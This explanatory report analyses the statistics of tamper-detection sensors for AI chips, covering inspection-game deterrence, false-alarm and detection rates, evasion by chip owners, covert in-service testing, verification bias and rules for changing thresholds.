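According to Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, several international safeguards systems already work this way. They also show that, for monitoring without a fixed end and under certain assumptions about how costs change with time, the inspector can choose a test by its average time to a false alarm and its average time to detect a violation. The same two quantities describe a CUSUM.

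A promise to inspect is credible only if the inspectorate has the resources to keep it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector who has a limited number of visits and can commit to a strategy, and finds that the inspectee complies as long as inspections remain. An inspectorate that can make 85 visits a month should therefore avoid letting owners see that it has used all 85 by the twentieth.

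The cost-minimising rule can undermine the promise without anyone intending it, because each tenfold cut in the estimated base rate raises the rule's likelihood-ratio cut-off tenfold. Starting from the cut-off of 100 in the worked case, it would take eight such cuts to push detection below 25%. If the penalty were only a tenth of the gain, detection would need to be at least 91%, and it would take three cuts to push it below that. A regulator can prevent this by capping the cut-off at the deterrence threshold.

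Reluctance to raise an alarm does similar damage. In one set of numerical examples by Avenhaus and Zamir, the operator diverted material 6% of the time when an alarm was a tenth as harmful to the inspector as an undetected diversion, and 82% of the time when it was nine-tenths as harmful. A treaty body that fears the diplomatic consequences of an alarm could have this problem even with an excellent sensor.

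### When every alarm is false

Suppose owners would alter 100 chips a year in the example fleet without an alarm, and the alarm deters all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the system still raises about 52,000 alarms a year, all of them false. The system prevents 100 alterations a year, but the alarm log doesn't show this benefit.

Avenhaus and Krieger define an inspection system as effective if the inspected party complies in equilibrium, and as efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. By that definition, nobody tampers under a perfectly effective system, so any alarm it raises is false, and an auditor who judged it by its share of true alarms would give it the worst possible score.

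A broken sensor would produce the same score, as would a fleet whose owners never wanted to tamper. Someone judging the system therefore needs evidence about its detection rate and about what owners would gain by tampering. If owners have a lot to gain and the sensor has been shown to work, deterrence plausibly explains the lack of true alarms.

A better sensor or a cheaper confirmation procedure could still reduce the 52,000 false alarms. Deterrence justifies only the false alarms that come with the detection rate required to deter tampering. In this fleet, a threshold that produces one false alarm a week might deter just as many owners.

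### A detector that encourages tampering

A badly set detector can increase tampering. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the low proportion of hackers among a computer network's users. An economic model can make that proportion depend on the detector, and the same model works for chips.

Assume that a physical inspection costs 1, always finds an alteration and is worth 10 when it does. Owners have a *d* of 10 and a *b* of 30, and false alarms cost them nothing, so a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter them. Inspectors visit a chip only if the expected value of the visit covers its cost. With no sensor, they visit 25% of chips at random, and the tampering rate settles at 10%, where the expected value of a visit equals its cost.

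The table adds a sensor with a d′ of 2.25 and compares two thresholds.

| Sensor setting | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Tampering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | – | – | 10% |
| High threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 12% |
| Lower threshold | 1 in 100 | 47% | 0.24% |

At the high threshold, visiting every chip that raises an alarm catches only 20% of tamperers, which isn't enough to deter owners. Inspectors would also have to visit some chips that raise no alarm. But those chips are slightly less likely than average to have been altered, so visiting them isn't worthwhile until the tampering rate reaches 12%. At the lower threshold, inspectors can deter owners by visiting about half of the chips that raise an alarm.

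A regulator who preferred the high threshold because it produces a tenth as many false alarms would end up with about 50 times as much tampering. An inspectorate committed to catching 25% of tamperers would avoid this problem at either threshold, but at the high one it would need to keep visiting chips that had raised no alarm.

### Covert adversaries and plausible excuses

In cryptography, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* models parties that want to cheat without being caught. In Cankaya's summary, to deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught must exceed the expected gain from cheating. This is the deterrence condition without false alarms. A covert adversary is easier to defend against than an open one, because a single failure to stay hidden exposes it.

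This helps most against large-scale cheating. If a state has to alter 10,000 chips to gain anything, a detection rate of about 1 in 35,000 per chip gives a 25% chance of catching at least one. The calculation assumes that detections are independent across chips. If all 10,000 alterations use the same method and the sensor can't detect it, altering more chips doesn't raise the chance of being caught.

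Exposure also requires that other people believe the alarm. A covert adversary can blame a malfunction, and the excuse is more convincing if most alarms really are malfunctions. If inspectors accept excuses for a share *x* of the tampering they detect, the effective detection rate is *D* × (1 − *x*). If *D* is 90% and deterrence requires an effective rate of at least 25%, deterrence fails once inspectors excuse more than 72% of the tampering they detect. If the penalty only equals the gain, it fails once they excuse more than 44%.

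Rejecting every excuse would also be a mistake. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The parties can keep a count of the excuses while following their agreed steps for investigating an anomaly.

An inspector can learn little from one malfunction, but repeated ones are harder to explain. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,000 per weekly check, the owner of 10,000 chips should see about one false alarm every two years. About one such owner in 5,000 would see five or more in one year by chance. Inspectors should first rule out a shared cause, such as a firmware update.

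### Alarms that an owner provokes

An owner might deliberately trigger false alarms, using disturbances that look like ordinary faults, so that inspectors start to ignore alarms or the regulator raises the threshold. Real tampering would then be less likely to be noticed. Under a treaty, a party could also use repeated false alarms to argue that the whole system is unreliable.

The danger is greatest if the regulator recalibrates automatically. Suppose it keeps the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000 by raising the threshold whenever readings become noisier. With a d′ of 6.03, the sensor detects 96% of altered chips. If an owner's disturbances increase the standard deviation by 20%, the detection rate falls to 78%. If they double it, the rate falls to 11%, too low to deter the owner in the first example. Because the false-alarm rate stays fixed, the number of alarms would look normal throughout.

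An owner's readings therefore shouldn't determine the threshold for that owner's chips, which is another reason to calibrate across several operators. The regulator could also investigate any site where the noise grows, and charge owners part of the cost of following up alarms above an agreed number. This would raise *e* for honest owners too but, judging by the first table, a modest charge would barely affect deterrence.

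### Attackers who practise on copies

A covert adversary gets only one chance against a chip in service, but can practise privately on copies. Cankaya expects an attacker to use only methods that have worked reliably on replicas of the verification system. Inspectors would then never see the failed attempts, and the detection rate in service could be far below the rate in the supplier's tests.

Attackers can use the rule of three too. An attacker who rehearses a method 11 times independently without setting off an alarm can be 95% confident that the detection rate for that method is below 25%. The owner in the first example could then go ahead, however high the supplier's average detection rate.

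Several defences limit what an attacker can learn from a copy. Each sensor can have its own secret setting, as in the radio experiment with the reflecting surface. A sensor can send its readings to a remote verifier without revealing whether they raised an alarm. Cankaya argues that several layers of defence help because the attacker must defeat them all at once on every attempt. Surprise visits and guards are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The verifier can also invite outside experts to attack the system first, so an attacker would need a method those experts had missed.

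### Publishing thresholds or keeping them secret

Publishing the threshold helps deter tampering, because owners have to know that detection is likely, and a promise to keep the threshold in place is more credible if they can check it. Publication also lets an accused owner challenge an alarm. If the threshold were secret, a regulator could quietly raise it to save money, or a rival state could suspect that someone had lowered it to manufacture an accusation. In Avenhaus and Okada, the announcement specifies which readings will raise an alarm, so it includes the threshold.

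The case for secrecy depends on whether an attacker can leave a smaller trace without giving up any gain. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that diverting less than a critical amount of material is worthless, so their operator can't benefit by staying just below the threshold. An owner who under-reports computation is in a similar position, because a smaller lie hides less. Someone who opens an enclosure may not face this tradeoff, if more careful work would disturb the sensor less and still give full access to the chip.

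This second kind of attacker can use a known threshold to decide how far to shift the readings. The threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is 4.26 standard deviations, so an attacker who kept the shift to two standard deviations would have about a 1% chance of setting off the alarm in any one check. If the readings were independent, a year of weekly checks would still have a 46% chance of raising at least one alarm. A CUSUM with a threshold of 16, tuned to that shift, would detect it in about eight weeks. Publishing the threshold for single readings is therefore less risky if the monitor also accumulates evidence across readings.

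The threshold may not stay secret. If the sensor stores it and signals an alarm locally, anyone with a copy of the sensor could find the threshold by trial and error. Former employees and suppliers may also know it. If the system depends on secrecy, disclosing the threshold could defeat the protection across the whole fleet at once.

A regulator can publish its policy and still keep its specific choices unpredictable. Maschler's inspector announces a mixed strategy, which gives the probability of each action but not the action the inspector will take on a given day. For chips, the regulator could publish the range of thresholds, the error rates, the penalties and the minimum chance of inspection. It would keep secret which chips it will visit and which threshold in the range applies to each chip that week. It could publish a cryptographic hash of these choices in advance and reveal them after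 the week ends, to show that it hadn't changed them.

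## Checking the error rates once chips are in service

A regulator that publishes its error rates needs to know whether they still hold in working data centres. It can measure the detection rate by having an authorised team secretly tamper with a few chips, and compare the number of false alarms with the number it expected. If inspectors open only the chips that raised alarms, they will miss the altered chips that the sensor failed to detect, and so overestimate how much tampering it catches.

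### Why laboratory rates may not hold

Staat and colleagues first tried their radio sensor in an empty aluminium box. When they put a computer mainboard or radio-absorbing plastic in the box, the needle stood out less, though they could still detect it at every position. In a real server, the readings jumped when the power supply's fans started, and again when the main fans did. A detection rate measured in the empty box would have been too optimistic.

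Conditions also depend on what the chips are doing. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that a server room warmed by about 5°C while its cluster trained large models, and that the heat may have caused some hardware failures. Better cooling then made those failures much less frequent. A tamper sensor calibrated before the training began would have had the wrong baseline.

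Chips in service also break down and need repairs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error records from a cluster of Nvidia chips to project that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. A sensor in that kind of cluster would go through far more repairs than one on a test bench. The most error-prone hardware component was a small control processor on the chip, so a check that relies on it might raise more false alarms than one that doesn't.

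### Tampering with chips on purpose

To measure detection in service, an inspectorate can run secret tests in five steps:

1. Agree with the chips' owner which kinds of tampering the test team may use, and how to stop a test that goes wrong.
2. Choose the chips and dates at random, and give an independent person a sealed list of them.
3. Alter the chips without telling the staff who handle alarms.
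4. Record whether the sensor raised an alarm, whether staff passed it on, and whether the follow-up checks confirmed it.
5. Restore the chips, and remove the test alarms from the counts of real ones.

The sealed list prevents an owner from passing off real tampering as a test. A few people at the site still need to know about each test for safety.

The records should track the sensor's errors separately from those of the people and checks that follow it. If a team altered 29 chips in the example fleet, the sensor would flag about 26 of them, but the hypothetical five-step process for reviewing alarms would confirm only about 19.

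The team also has to decide how long to leave an alteration in place. If each weekly check independently has a 90% chance of catching it, three checks together have a 99.9% chance. The team therefore can't learn much about the detection rate per check from a test that counts any detection within three weeks as a success.

Tamper-responding chips are more expensive to test, because a successful detection may destroy the chip. If the Chip Security Act makes companies report evidence of tampering, regulators would also need a way to identify authorised tests afterwards, so that they don't count those tests as violations.

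### Why 29 tests

If a sensor's detection rate is *d*, the probability that it catches every one of *n* independent test alterations is *dⁿ*. For a detection rate of 90% and 29 tests:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

A sensor with a detection rate below 90% would have an even smaller chance of catching all 29, so if a sensor catches them all, we can say with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 90%. With 28 tests, a sensor with a 90% detection rate would have a 5.2% chance of catching them all, which is just above the 5% limit.

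This test is hard for a supplier to pass. A sensor with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing all 29 tests, and one with a rate of 99% has a 75% chance. A plan that allows one miss needs 46 tests to support the same claim. The inspectorate has to set the plan before testing starts, because a supplier who can restart the count after each miss will eventually get 29 detections in a row from almost any sensor.

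Engineers use the same calculation when they look for cracks in metal parts. Forsyth, Suits and colleagues cite a NASA method that requires 29 flawed specimens, and give guidance for demonstrations with fewer. According to AFGROW, a source on crack growth in aircraft, NASA qualifies inspection vendors with cracks of a single size, and the result applies only to that size. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* warns that the claim may not be valid if the target size varies between trials.

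Detecting 29 needle insertions is no evidence that an alarm will detect altered firmware. An inspectorate that wants the same assurance for five kinds of tampering needs 145 tests, 29 for each. The tests also need to be spread across sites and chip batches, since 29 tests on one server are unlikely to be independent.

According to AFGROW, the US Air Force and many others prefer to estimate how detection changes with crack size. The same approach might suit the radio sensor. Staat and colleagues found that a needle barely registered until it was about 10 mm inside the box, and that its effect then grew roughly in proportion to its depth. Testing several depths would show where detection becomes unreliable.

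### Covert tests of building guards

*Federal Protective Service* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, describes a covert-testing programme in building security. GAO investigators tried to enter 14 federal buildings carrying a bag that contained a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. Guards detected the item in 14 of 27 tests. GAO chose the buildings for variety rather than at random, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for all federal buildings.

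The Federal Protective Service, which oversees the guards, also runs its own tests. GAO examined 529 records from 2020 to 2023 and excluded 41, for reasons such as a description that didn't support the stated outcome. Guards had missed the item in about half of the other 488. Guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items over the same four years, but we can't judge the screening from that total without knowing how many items got through.

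Poor records made the tests less useful. Staff recorded similar outcomes sometimes as a pass and sometimes as a failure. They gave "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80% of cases, including some where the description pointed to faulty equipment or a badly conducted second search. An inspectorate for chips could avoid this by defining a pass before the tests start and requiring staff to record a specific cause for every miss.

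Newer GAO tests show how much the result depends on what the testers try, a difference that an average would hide. Government Executive (2026) reports that staff at veterans' medical facilities failed to notice or respond in 25 of 26 tests in which an investigator drank from what looked like a bottle of alcohol in a waiting room. Investigators got into nonpublic areas at eight of 16 facilities.

### Counting false alarms

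At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,000 per check, we expect one false alarm a week from the example fleet. If false alarms are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ alarms a week, the probability of exactly *k* is:

e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ *k*!

When the expected average is one alarm a week, the probability of six or more in a week is about 6 in 10,000, which would happen by chance about once in 32 years. The expected number must also include true alarms. If they add 0.2 a week, the probability of six or more rises to about 15 in 10,000.

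A weekly limit of six catches sudden surges well but is slow to catch smaller changes. If the false-alarm rate doubled, the weekly count would take more than a year on average to reach six. The regulator can also add up the alarms over 13 weeks. A total of 26 or more has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 at the expected rate, and about 50% if the rate has doubled.

Too few alarms can also be a sign of a problem. If the system were working as expected, the probability of seven weeks without an alarm would be about 9 in 10,000, so a gap that long may mean that the sensors have stopped working or that somebody has raised the threshold.

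A surge has several possible explanations, and grouping the alarms can help to separate them.

| Explanation | Where the alarms would appear |
|---|---|
| Faulty firmware update | On one version, at many sites, soon after the update |
| Cooling failure or hot weather | On the hottest chips, at one site or in one region |
| Defective or ageing batch | In one batch, at several sites |
| Real tampering | Often at one owner's sites, with no link to firmware or heat |
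| False alarms provoked by an owner | At that owner's sites, but inspectors find no alteration |
| Change to the sensor or the threshold | Wherever the change applies |

Suppose four of six alarms come from one of the fleet's 100 data centres. If the alarms were independent and the data centres were the same size, the chance of at least four coming from the same data centre would be about 1 in 68,000. The inspectorate should look for a local cause, but this result doesn't show whether that cause is tampering or a broken cooling system.

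Site and batch groups often overlap. If one site received all the chips from a faulty batch, its alarms could point to a problem with either the site or the batch. Engineers can't tell which by comparing the site with others, so they may have to move some of the chips or test them elsewhere.

The effect of firmware is easier to separate because operators can install an update on a random tenth of the fleet first. Those 100,000 chips should produce about 0.1 false alarms in a week. At that rate, the probability of three or more is about 2 in 10,000, so seeing that many would justify stopping the update before it reached the other 900,000 chips.

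### Misses among chips that raised no alarm

Verification bias occurs when a test's result affects whether anyone checks it. If inspectors open only the chips that raised alarms, the sensor will have caught every altered chip they find, so its detection rate will appear to be 100%.

Suppose customs officers seize 10,000 chips and the sensor raises an alarm on 150 of them. Inspectors open all 150 and a random tenth of the rest.

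| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 150 | 9,850 |
| Chips inspected | 150 | 985 |
| Altered chips found | 120 | 8 |
| Estimated altered chips | 120 | 80 |

Because inspectors opened only a tenth of the silent chips, each altered one they found represents about ten. The corrected estimate is:

detection rate = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + altered silent chips found ÷ share of silent chips inspected)

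This gives 120 ÷ (120 + 80), or 60%. Without scaling up from the inspected chips, the result would be 120 ÷ 128, or 94%. The bias also makes the false-alarm rate look too high, because inspectors open few of the unaltered chips that raised no alarm. That rate is 3% among the inspected chips but 0.3% after correction.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar example from cancer screening, in which the correction lowers the test's detection rate from 91% to 57%. They also show that the corrected rate can be unstable. If doctors find one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 patients they check after a normal scan, the corrected rate rises from 77% to 87%.

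In the seizure example, finding eight altered silent chips is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 43% to 77%. The rate is much harder to estimate in the example fleet, because an average sweep misses only one altered chip among a million chips. Even if inspectors opened 100,000 silent chips, they would have a 90% chance of not finding it. The true detection rate is 90%, but they would estimate 100% if they didn't find the chip and 47% if they did.

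When tampering is this rare, secret tests are a better way to measure detection, because the test team knows how many chips it altered. Opening some chips that raised no alarm is still worthwhile, since it might reveal a kind of tampering the team hadn't thought of.

The correction also assumes that inspectors choose silent chips at random and examine them properly. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that if positive results get a better follow-up test than negative ones, both the detection rate and the share of correct negatives look too high. Inspectors would make this mistake if they sent chips that raised alarms to a laboratory but only glanced at the seals on the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it easy to check chips for tampering if they have good tamper evidence, but inspectors can't use that evidence to find the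 tampering it misses.

### Rules for changing a threshold

Raising the threshold may be the right response to a surge of false alarms, but a regulator who chooses a new threshold and tests it on the same data will probably underestimate its error rates. Before choosing, the regulator should set aside all the data from some chips and sites, and use it only for the final test. Setting aside random readings wouldn't be enough, because readings from the same chip are too similar.

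The same problem affects detection tests. Suppose a supplier tries ten versions of a sensor on 29 test alterations each, and every version has a true detection rate of 90%. There is a 38% chance that at least one version catches all 29. The supplier could then advertise that version as the best, so the regulator should require 29 new tests of whichever version the supplier chooses.

Each threshold change should have a written record of the old and new values, the reason, the data and the expected effect on both error rates. Under a treaty, all the parties should agree to the change. They could allow an emergency change during a serious fault, but it should expire automatically after a few weeks unless they confirm it.

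Changes to hardware or firmware can alter the error rates even if the threshold stays the same. Replacing a fan or retuning the reflecting surface that Shaygan Tabar and colleagues added to a radio sensor could do this. Each change therefore needs a fresh test. With five kinds of tampering and three firmware updates a year, a full set of tests would require 435 alterations a year. The parties could reduce this by agreeing which updates can't affect the sensor and giving those a smaller test.

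The rates need regular checks even without a known change. O'Gara and colleagues recommend reviewing hardware mechanisms and the related policies at least once a year. They assume that AI chips last about three years, or that a new generation arrives every two years, so a regulator would often be testing new hardware anyway.

### Who could run the checks

The people who run the tests should be independent of those who handle the alarms. For export controls, the Commerce Department could hire outside auditors. The chip's manufacturer knows the hardware best but would have a commercial reason to report good results. Under a treaty, a joint team could run the tests, although each side might worry that the other would use a test to steal secrets or install something harmful.

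The two sides could rely less on each other's records if they used instruments that both had inspected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes mutually vetted devices that log a random sample of the data moving between chips, and sensors outside the chips that record the chips' power use. The power readings could help show whether a surge in alarms coincided with a change in workload.

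Operators would have to share at least:

- the number of checks completed, including those that raised no alarm
- the time and result of each alarm
- each chip's batch, site and firmware version
- its approximate temperature at the time of each check
- the dates of repairs and replacements

Without the number of completed checks, a regulator can't tell whether fewer alarms mean a lower false-alarm rate or fewer checks.

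Some operators may already collect much of this data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software groups chips by location, flags unusual temperatures and power use, and includes integrity checks. Nvidia originally described it as an optional service for customers to install. An operator that can switch off its own monitoring could leave gaps in the record.

Operators don't need to share their models or training data for these calculations. Detailed power and temperature records could still reveal when a company is training a large model, so operators could report temperature ranges instead of continuous readings. O'Gara and colleagues argue that mechanisms should disclose only narrowly specified data, to as few people as necessary.
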